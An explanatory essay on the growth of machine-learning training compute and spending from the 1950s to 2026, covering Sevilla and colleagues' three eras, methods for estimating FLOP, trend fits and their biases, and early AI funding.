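# The eras of machine learning: how computing power and investment grew from the 1950s to 2026

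## What is being measured, and the three eras in brief

Machine learning, which dates back to the early 1950s, is the branch of computer science that studies programs that improve at a task by working through examples. One way to measure its growth is to count the arithmetic operations used to build each system. That count has risen from tens of thousands for the earliest machines to about 500 trillion trillion for one of the largest models of 2025. The three eras of machine learning are periods in which the count grew at very different rates.

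### Learning from examples

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. To make one read handwritten digits, a programmer would have to describe the shape of a 7 in code, then add exceptions for people who cross the stem or curl the top. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of labelled images and a procedure that adjusts numbers in the program until its answers match the labels. The rule for recognizing a 7 ends up spread over many of these numbers, without anyone having written it.

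In most important systems since 2010, those numbers belong to a neural network, a set of simple units arranged in layers and loosely modeled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum, usually after a small transformation, to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable values are the network's parameters. Veronika Samborska, in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), compares them to knobs. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

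Training sets the network's parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It then repeats this with the next example. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on almost 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

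Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popular accounts often treat as the start of deep learning, had only eight.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. According to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a dataset on AI models, the count normally covers only the final training run because researchers rarely report the compute they used on trial runs and failures.

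A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and AlexNet shows how the rate and the total fit together. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez assumed that the cards averaged a third of their top speed:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

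They could also estimate training compute from the network's design. Running one example through the network takes a known number of multiply-and-add steps, each worth two FLOP, and correcting the network afterward takes about twice as much compute as the run. So they multiplied the number of steps by six, then by the number of examples run through the network in training. For AlexNet, this gave nearly the same answer as the other method. Training compute climbs so steeply because a bigger network needs more steps per example, more data means more examples, and developers have tended to increase both at once.

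These totals are so large that they are written in powers of ten, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's records, a small vision network from Montreal took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to train in May 2010. AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. The total for Grok 4 is twelve orders of magnitude larger than the total for the Montreal network fifteen years earlier.

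For growth, the usual measure is the doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, then

growth factor per year = 2^(12/T)

A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. One that doubles every 20 months goes through 0.6 doublings in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Over ten years, the first grows by a factor of about a million and the second by a factor of 64.

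### Money times operations per dollar

Every operation costs something, if only a sliver of the chip's price and of the electricity bill. For any training run, therefore:

training compute = money spent × operations bought per dollar

This relationship holds by definition, so training compute can grow only through bigger budgets, cheaper computation, or both. The yearly growth factors multiply, so if budgets triple and a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as it did the year before, training compute grows 4.2-fold.

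Much of the fall in the price of computation comes from the trend known as Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law is an observation about manufacturing, not a law of physics. Strictly, it concerns the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, though people often apply it to speed or price. Operations per dollar also depend on the chip's design and the cost of powering and cooling it, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

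USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US government commission, defines a GPU, or graphics processing unit, as a chip that can do many calculations at the same time, unlike an ordinary processor. A data centre is a building full of networked computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre known in November 2026, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

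Cheaper chips can supply only part of the growth in training compute. Operations per dollar double every 2.5 years for GPUs according to Our World in Data, about every two years according to *Increased Compute Efficiency*, and every 1.7 years since 2023 according to Epoch AI. These estimates correspond to yearly growth factors of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. Shorter number formats, which let a chip do more operations at lower precision, have added up to another factor of ten, or 1.26 a year if spread over a decade. Even the highest estimates combined give a yearly factor below 2, so when training compute quadruples every year, budgets have to at least double.

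Recent figures fit the identity well. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, that training costs have grown 3.5× a year, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year. The last two rates multiply to 5.2, which is close to 5 partly by luck, since the chip figure starts only in 2023.

Over a longer period, higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that notable models used about 10¹⁵ FLOP on average in 2010, while Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a published figure, used 10²⁵. Compute therefore rose ten-billion-fold while compute per dollar rose perhaps 50- to 200-fold, which implies that spending grew by a factor of at least 50 million. This overstates the growth because it compares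 an average model with the largest one. Still, a factor of that size is more plausible than it sounds because the starting point was so low. One of AlexNet's two graphics cards could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP in about half an hour.

### The three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training compute for about 120 notable models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used) and divided their history into three eras. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months in the era before deep learning, from the early 1950s to about 2010. It doubled roughly every six months in the deep learning era, which began about 2010. The large-scale era began about late 2015, when some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the existing trend implied. Compute for these large models doubled about every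 10 months.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 32× |
| Training compute, era before deep learning | 20 months | 1.5× | 0.18 | 64× |
| Training compute, large-scale models from late 2015 | 10 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | about 4,000× |
| Training compute, deep learning era | 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | about 1 million× |
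| Training compute, leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | nearly 10 million× |

The deep learning trend continued during the large-scale era. The compute used for smaller models kept doubling about every six months, while the large models formed a separate trend that started much higher and grew more slowly. The 2010 break is better established than the start of the large-scale era. Epoch AI's summary of the study lists the division into three eras among its "more speculative" contributions, and earlier work had found only two.

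Machines could learn long before 2010. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built Theseus, a robotic mouse that stored its route through a maze in relay circuits. Our World in Data counts 40 data points for it, one for each wall. Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, and Arthur Samuel wrote about a checkers program that could learn in 1959. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of several layers to read handwritten postal codes. The first era is named for the absence of deep learning as the field's standard method, though a few networks had several layers by its end. Compute in those decades grew at close to the pace of Moore's law, so falling hardware prices could account for most of the increase without a large rise in budgets.

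### Why compute is the yardstick

Progress in machine learning depends on algorithms, data and compute. OpenAI's analysts charted compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas innovation in algorithms and the contribution of data are hard to track. Compute can be measured in the same unit for Rosenblatt's perceptron and a language model from nearly 70 years later. Anyone who knows the hardware and the running time, or the size of the network and the number of examples, can estimate the total even if the developers never published one. For some early systems, which worked in whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

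The estimates are rough. Epoch AI treats its best-documented figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, less certain ones to within a factor of 10, and the most speculative to within a factor of 31, each with 90% confidence. For systems older than 2012, OpenAI aimed only at the right order of magnitude. But the record spans about 22 orders of magnitude, from some 30,000 FLOP at the start of the fitted trend in 1952 to Grok 4, so an error of one and a half orders of magnitude has little effect on the overall trend, though it can easily reverse the ranking of two models from the same year.

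Compute is also useful for a history of investment because it tracks cost. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists this among compute's advantages for regulators, along with the fact that developers can estimate it before training. The European Union's AI Act already relies on compute, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

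That presumption is a legal shortcut, because training compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" in 2024, and estimated that increases in scale had produced about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models. That leaves about a third for other causes, mainly better methods. Compute and capability can therefore diverge widely. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper, and Epoch AI estimates that the model in that paper took 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Google's neural translation system from the year before took about 900 times as much.

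Training compute has also become less closely linked to ability in recent years. Erben and colleagues point to models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by doing more computation when they are used. Their training totals do not include this computation.

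## How the eras were found in the record of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues derived the three eras from a list of 123 machine learning systems published between 1952 and early 2022. They recorded a date and a training compute estimate for each system and plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. They then fitted lines to different stretches of the plot. Earlier lists were much shorter. OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered 15 systems, and a 2019 addendum added ten papers from before 2012.

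### Choosing the systems

No one could estimate compute for every learning program of the past seventy years, so the trend depends on which programs the researchers picked. A paper had to describe a system with an explicit learning component, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important gain in performance, or use in a notable setting. If two papers described the same system, the researchers excluded the less influential one. They found candidates in literature reviews, histories of the field, older datasets, the most-cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals.

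Citations take years to accumulate, so for systems from 2020 onward the researchers relied on their own judgment. This affects a good part of the data, because the list is heavily weighted toward recent work. About four-fifths of the systems from 2010 or later are from 2016 or later.

Before fitting anything, they removed systems that had used unusually little compute for their time. For each system they calculated a score,

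z = (log of its compute − average log compute of its neighbours) ÷ standard deviation of the neighbours

where the neighbours are the systems published within 1.5 years of it. They dropped any system that scored below −2. Many of these came from fields that were new to machine learning, such as poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. They kept systems with unusually high compute because those were the ones they most wanted to study. Trimming only from the bottom raises the fitted line slightly. It also steepens the line if the trimmed systems are mostly recent, though with so few removed the effect should be small.

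### Estimating compute from operations

Many papers do not report their training compute. For these, the researchers estimated it with the two methods OpenAI had applied to AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both in detail.

One method of estimating training compute counts operations, about six per training example for each connection between units. Two are for the run through the network (the forward pass) and four are for the correction afterward (the backward pass). The backward pass takes twice as many operations because the computer makes two calculations at each layer, each with about as many operations as the forward pass. The first finds how the error would change with each connection's weight. The second finds how the error would change with each number that entered the layer, which the computer needs to know to continue to the previous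 layer.

In a transformer language model, nearly every parameter is the weight of one connection, and each token counts as an example. This gives a formula that researchers use widely:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

This agrees with the figure in Epoch AI's records. The token count already counts text each time the network trained on it. When developers report only the size of the dataset, the product must also include the number of passes through it.

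The shortcut fails when the number of parameters differs from the number of connections. A convolutional network, the usual design for images in the 2010s, applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture. Each weight is used in many multiplications per image, so a count based on parameters is far too low. For some large language models, such a count is too high because they route each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. The count should then include only the connections in the active experts.

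Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts the operations in the original transformer of 2017 layer by layer, which provides a good test of the parameter formula. The forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token. The developers trained the network for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, and multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The parameter formula gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸, a third more. Most of the gap arises because the formula counts some 60 million parameters in the tables that convert words to numbers, and looking up an entry in a table involves no arithmetic.

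### Estimating compute from chip time

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average fraction of their advertised peak speed that chips reach during training. It is always below one because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips over a network. Epoch AI measured rates between 30% and 75% for image networks on single graphics cards. Large runs spread over many chips tend to be less efficient. Google engineers reported 25% for GPT-3, while a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying hard to raise utilisation reached 43% to 52%. When a paper gives no rate, Epoch AI's guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

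Image GPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2020 to generate pictures, shows how many guesses this can take. OpenAI stated only that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of time on Nvidia's V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second if it works with short, 16-bit numbers. OpenAI did not say that it had used them, but Epoch AI assumed so, because large companies have good reason to optimize an expensive run. With utilisation at 30%:

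2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The number format alone can change an estimate several-fold. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 chip but did not report the format, so Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain by a factor of four. Some papers do not name the chip, and for these the guide recommends using the average peak speed of the chips in papers from the same year. That average rose 41-fold between 2012 and 2021 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Part of the estimated growth in compute for these systems therefore comes from assuming that their chips got faster, which is reasonable because chips in general did.

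Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is hard for outsiders to know. It had enough information to try both methods on a handful of models, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

### Fitting the lines

With a date and an estimate for each system, the researchers fitted a log-linear regression, which is an ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithm of compute:

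log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

Here *a* sets the level of the line, and the slope *b* is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains in a year. The doubling time follows from the slope alone:

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ b ≈ 3.61 ÷ b

A slope of 0.17 corresponds to a doubling time of about 21 months, and a slope of 0.65 to one of 5.6 months.

A bootstrap estimated how much chance could have affected the slope. Each run drew a random sample of systems from the list, allowing repeats, and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to represent errors in the estimates. The line was then refitted to the sample. The reported interval is the middle 95% of the doubling times from 1,000 runs.

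| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 | 0.77 |
| All | 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6 to 25.0 | 0.83 |
| All | 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 | 0.70 |
| All | 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 0.58 |
| Vision | 2009–2022 | 25 | 6.0 | 5.1 to 7.4 | – |
| Language | 2009–2022 | 36 | 4.8 | 4.1 to 6.2 | – |
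| Games | 2009–2022 | 13 | 4.5 | −4.1 to 35.5 | – |
| Other fields | 2009–2022 | 19 | 6.8 | 5.8 to 8.2 | – |

R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. A value of 0.70 means that date explains 70% of that variation, but individual systems can still lie far above or below the line.

Training compute grew much faster from 2010 onward. Along the fitted line for 1952 to 2009, it rose from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, nearly ten orders of magnitude in 58 years. From 2010 to 2022, it rose from 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP, almost eight orders of magnitude in 12 years. The ranges of plausible doubling times for the two periods are far apart. The fastest doubling time consistent with the early data is 16 months, and the slowest consistent with the later data is about six months.

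The exact date of the change is harder to determine from the data. The researchers chose 2010 based on when deep learning methods came into use, and using 2012 instead gave almost the same doubling times. The data show no clear jump at either date. The early trend line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts five times higher. That gap is well within the scatter, since the training compute of five systems from 2010 alone varies by a factor of about 150 in Epoch AI's current list.

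Sevilla and colleagues also tried a stricter selection, using only systems that had set a new record for training compute. Training compute doubled every 19.9 months across the ten record-setting systems up to 2009, and every 7.2 months across the seven between 2009 and 2016, with an interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months. They caution against relying on this fit because a few unusually large projects can dominate it. Still, the same acceleration appears with a quite different choice of systems.

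### The same growth in different fields

A single trend line through all systems could be misleading if the mix of systems changed. For example, if language models had always used more compute than image models, a gradual shift in research from images to language would make the line slope upward even if compute had stayed constant within each group.

The results by field are good evidence against this for the years up to 2022. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems, close to the 5.6 months for all systems together, and the intervals for vision and language overlap. For nineteen systems from smaller fields, including speech, drawing, driving and robotics, it doubled every 6.8 months. Compute therefore grew within fields, at broadly similar rates.

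Games are the exception, because the data support no trend for them. The central estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, but the interval runs from −4.1 to 35.5 months, and a negative doubling time means that compute fell over time in some of the bootstrap samples. There are only 13 systems, some from large companies and some from small projects, and the researchers suggest that different games may need very different amounts of compute.

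### Which figures to use

The 2022 paper gives three doubling times for the era before deep learning: 20 months in its abstract, 18 in its conclusion and 21.3 in its tables. The 18 may be a rounding error, because the tables print the slope as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which converts to 18 months, while the unrounded slope of about 0.17 converts to 21. The 20 is a fair round number, and the fit for 1952 to 2011 gives 19.6. All three lie inside the 95% interval, but the choice matters when extrapolating over the whole era. Over 58 years, doubling every 18 months gives six more doublings than doubling every 21.3 months, or about 64 times as much compute.

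The paper's summary of its main results contains a more serious slip. Its table shows compute for ordinary-sized models rising from 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 to 2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. These figures are inconsistent, because that much growth over 12 years implies a doubling time of about a year. At the stated rate, the trend line would reach 2 × 10¹⁸ around the middle of 2015, so the end value may come from a fit to a shorter period. The paper's fuller regression table ends the same trend line at 2 × 10²², which matches its slope. The figures above for the periods before and after 2010 come from that fuller table.

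The paper has smaller inconsistencies about the discarded systems. Their number is five in the main text but seven in a figure caption, and the window for choosing neighbours is 1.5 years in one place and two years in another. Neither discrepancy could change the doubling times by much.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor moves the whole line up or down but doesn't change the doubling time. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks over the years. The bootstrap does not test for such errors, because it varies each estimate independently, and independent errors largely cancel out.

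Utilisation is one possible source of shared error. In a footnote to their summary of the study, Sevilla and colleagues say they often assumed a rate of 10%, a third or a quarter of what the estimation guide recommends. If 10% was too low by the same factor for every system, the trend line is too low but its slope is right. But engineers have learned to use more of their chips' capacity. If true utilisation tripled between 2010 and 2022 while the estimates assumed a constant rate, the real doubling time would be about 5.3 months instead of 5.6.

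The count also leaves out trial runs and failures. If trial runs took a constant share of total compute, leaving them out again affects only the level, not the growth rate. That share could well have fallen, because a developer can repeat a cheap run many times but an expensive one only a few. If trial runs used ten times as much compute as the final run in 2010, but only an equal amount in 2022, total compute would have doubled every 6.2 months. These numbers are invented and deliberately fairly extreme, yet they change the doubling time by little more than half a month.

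Famous papers tend to describe bigger systems than obscure ones. Sevilla and colleagues argue that adding lesser-known papers evenly across the decades would lower the trend line without changing its slope. In practice, more of the added papers would come from the 2000s than from the 1960s, because minor papers from the 2000s are much easier to find. Their small systems would lower the end of the pre-2010 trend, making its doubling time slightly longer and the contrast with the deep learning era slightly greater. The researchers also list a bias toward work written in English, but expect it to matter little because nearly all notable machine learning papers are in English.

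For the period after 2010, they expect the preference for famous models to make growth look slower than it was, since the largest models had a longer doubling time than the rest. This may not be right, because adding large models at the recent end of a trend line would normally make it steeper. The effect is small either way, since the doubling time stayed at 5.6 months when they left out the 21 largest models of the period.

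Undisclosed commercial systems are a clearer problem, because the list depends mainly on academic publications and companies do not always publish their largest models. The missing systems would be recent and large, so leaving them out would make growth look slower than it was.

None of these biases is nearly large enough to explain the break. At its earlier pace, compute would have risen by two orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2022, but the fitted line rises by nearly eight. Errors in the estimates could account for the difference only if they had shifted by almost six orders of magnitude over those 12 years.

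The doubling time before 2010 is much less certain than the break itself. The estimate rests on 19 systems over 58 years, about one every three years, and they are the ones that historians and textbook authors chose to remember. Its 95% interval runs from 14-fold to 170-fold growth per decade, a range that easily includes the 32-fold growth of Moore's law. The data are therefore consistent with compute merely keeping pace with cheaper chips, but also with budgets that rose substantially or shrank. The 2019 addendum to OpenAI's analysis had found a doubling time of about two years from its own small set of early papers, which gives some support to the slower half of the range.

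### The record since 2022

Epoch AI has maintained and extended the dataset since the paper came out. It held over 800 notable models by June 2024 and 3,545 models of all kinds on June 13, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. The 2026 total is not comparable with the original 123 because Epoch AI expanded its documentation in July 2025 from notable models to every machine learning model in the database, according to its *Changelog*. A fairer comparison is between the 98 systems used in the 2022 fit for the years after 2010 and the 428 used in Epoch AI's current fit, all of them notable models with a known date and a compute estimate.

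For those 428 models, Epoch AI finds that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Its headline figure is 4.4-fold, equivalent to doubling every 5.6 months. The rate from the 2022 paper has therefore held at least up to September 2025, the date of the newest model in the list. A cruder check, comparing the medians of the earliest and latest models, gives a similar rate of a little over fourfold a year. The median was roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the ten models from 2010 and 2011, and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 22 from 2025.

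The newer fit also settles the worry about discarded systems, because it finds growth no slower with low-compute systems included. Epoch AI mentions no trimming of low values, and its list includes a program that plays Hanabi and Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that used less compute than several systems from 2012.

This is weaker confirmation than it might seem from 428 models, because many of them predate the 2022 paper and have shaped the trend from the start. Newer models alone give a much less precise estimate. Epoch AI's 2024 re-analysis put growth since February 2022 at 4.4-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

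The rules for inclusion have changed too. A paper now needs more than 5,000 citations to count as notable on citations alone, up from 1,000, though the database's page still gave the old figure in July 2026. A model can also qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. This rule probably makes the trend line somewhat steeper, because it selects for large training runs, whose size is what the trend measures, and its threshold rises as the biggest runs get more expensive.

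The mix of models has also shifted from images to language. Nine of the ten models from 2010 and 2011 are image systems, while 21 of the 22 from 2025 work with language. In the 2022 data, training compute grew faster for language models than for image models, so this shift may explain some of the recent growth in the combined trend.

Secrecy has become a bigger difficulty. When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI may estimate the training compute from test scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known. It then uses these curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. This estimate is too high if the developer has better methods, which can achieve the same scores with less compute. To limit this error for leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI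 fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Its figure for GPT-4 is based instead on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time, and Epoch AI classes it as speculative.

Even old entries can change drastically. The 2022 paper cites a comparison in which GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. In Epoch AI's current list, the ratio is about 480. A revision that large has little effect on the trend line for all models, because it changes one system among hundreds, especially if that system is near the middle of the period. It could have a much larger effect on a trend based on a small group of very large models.

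Epoch AI's re-estimates both start in 2010, so the doubling time for the earlier era is still based on the original 19 systems, although the database now contains 215 models from before 2010.

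## Before 2010: cheaper hardware and public money that came and went

Before 2010, the amount of computing used to train models grew only about as fast as computers got cheaper, so researchers could train larger models without spending much more on each run. Governments raised and cut funding for artificial intelligence (AI) several times during this period, but most of the money went to software that did not learn.

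### How much budgets grew

Training compute equals money spent times operations bought per dollar, so

growth in spending per run = growth in training compute ÷ growth in operations per dollar

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend in which training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2009, or nearly 33 doublings in 58 years. If operations per dollar doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, they doubled 29 times. The remaining 3.7 doublings imply that spending per training run rose about 13-fold, or 4.5% a year. US consumer prices rose about eightfold over the same period, so the real increase would be less than twofold. If training compute instead doubled every two years, as OpenAI found for the older systems it studied, spending would not have risen.

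The result depends heavily on the doubling times. If compute doubled every 16.2 months, the fast end of the 95% interval, spending per run would have risen 16,000-fold, but at the slow end, 31.3 months, it would have fallen by a factor of about 100. If operations per dollar doubled every 20 months instead of 24, spending would have fallen by three-quarters.

The size of the runs is firmer evidence that budgets stayed small. Even in 2009, the fitted line had reached only 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per run. A desktop computer sustaining ten billion operations a second, a reasonable rate for the time, could finish such a run in about five and a half hours, so the cost would have been negligible for a university department.

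OpenAI's analysts think researchers were probably limited by how much compute they could use and how much they were willing to pay for bigger experiments. The limits differed from one system to the next.

### What held the early systems back

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, from the late 1950s, was an electronic machine for recognizing images. *Between the Booms*, a 2024 column by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a crude 400-pixel camera that fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. During training, the machine strengthened or weakened its weights to fit the examples.

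The perceptron's main limit was its method. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights can recognize only a restricted range of patterns. For instance, no such unit can learn to switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit switches on if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where each input x is 0 or 1, each w is a weight and t is a threshold. The unit must respond to either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t must be zero or more. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on. More training cannot help, because no suitable weights exist.

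Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored each position by adding up weighted features, such as control of the centre. It then looked several moves ahead and adjusted the weights to bring its first score closer to the one it had reached by looking ahead. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program could beat him after eight to ten hours of play. His IBM 704 could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second, so ten hours allowed at most about 4 × 10⁸ operations. That is about 700 times the fitted trend line for 1959, perhaps because Samuel worked for IBM. Here too, the method was the limit, since the program could reweight the features Samuel had listed but was poor at finding new ones.

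A network with extra layers avoids the perceptron's restriction, but each weight then affects the output along many paths, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed to an error. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation as a solution to this problem in the journal *Nature*. Backpropagation is the backward pass now standard in training.

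Once researchers had a workable method, data and hardware became the main limits. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used backpropagation to train ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle by camera. It had about 37,000 connections and trained on 1,200 road images, going through the set 40 times:

6 × 37,000 × 1,200 × 40 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The images were simulated, because photographing real roads in enough different conditions was impractical.

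Bell Labs had an easier time with data, because the US Postal Service wanted machines to read ZIP codes and supplied handwritten digits. By 1996 the company NCR was using the laboratory's networks in commercial cheque readers. LeNet-5, a convolutional network that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 1998, had 60,000 parameters but about 341,000 connections, since it reused the same weights across the image. It went through 60,000 digit images 20 times:

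6 × 341,000 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP

This is almost exactly on the fitted trend line. Training took two to three days on one processor of a server, so a leading industrial laboratory did not need to buy special equipment. The digits were tiny images in only ten categories. Ordinary photographs would have required a much larger network and far more labelled examples.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, generated its own training data by playing against itself. Its network estimated each side's chance of winning. After every move, the program shifted its previous estimate toward the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted its estimate toward the actual result. In 1992, Tesauro reported training runs of up to 200,000 games. The approach was much less successful in chess and Go, which have no dice to push the program into unfamiliar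 positions.

### Statistical methods

Speech recognition benefited greatly from cheaper hardware. In the 1970s James and Janet Baker began using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, such as words, and estimate from examples how likely each state is to follow another. This helps a program choose between words that sound alike. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US public support for computing, the Bakers' program at IBM recognized 1,000 words and needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. In 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a program for personal computers that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

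If a sentence takes four seconds to say, the IBM program was 900 times too slow to keep up with speech. Doubling every two years for twenty years gives about a thousandfold improvement. The two figures match partly by luck, because the software also improved and a personal computer costs far less than a mainframe. The comparison also covers only running a model, not training one. Still, cheaper hardware made a known method practical without anyone having to spend more.

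Text to train such models was scarce before the web. Haigh recounts that the best source IBM's speech group found was about 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions.

From the late 1990s, many researchers preferred support vector machines to neural networks. A support vector machine, as Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described it in 1995, separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The calculation has a single best solution, whereas the result of training a neural network depends on its random starting weights. But the standard method compares training examples in pairs, so the full table of comparisons for 60,000 examples has 3.6 billion entries, and ten times as many examples need a table a hundred times larger. Practical versions avoid storing the whole table,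 but the computation they need still grows faster than the amount of data. Support vector machines therefore worked well with thousands of examples, and researchers had little reason to buy enough compute for millions.

### Public money for rules and logic

For most of this period, mainstream AI research was symbolic. Researchers wrote facts and rules in logical form, and a program searched through combinations of them for an answer. Funding records do not separate this work from machine learning, so the evidence on how much money each received is indirect and comes mainly from which laboratories received grants and what they worked on.

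Early funding for AI was small. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation agreed to pay $7,500 for the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

Funding rose sharply after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research. Project MAC, its programme at MIT for letting many people share one computer, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or about $770,000 a year. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh's 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, reports that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's AI money went to MIT and Stanford, with Carnegie Mellon catching up by the 1970s. Haigh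 adds that the sums were small compared with spending on other military computing projects, such as the SAGE air defence network.

The founders of all three laboratories favoured symbolic AI, and their influence reached well beyond their own grants. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) identifies seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The leading textbook, by the director of MIT's AI laboratory, never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her competing 1983 textbook.

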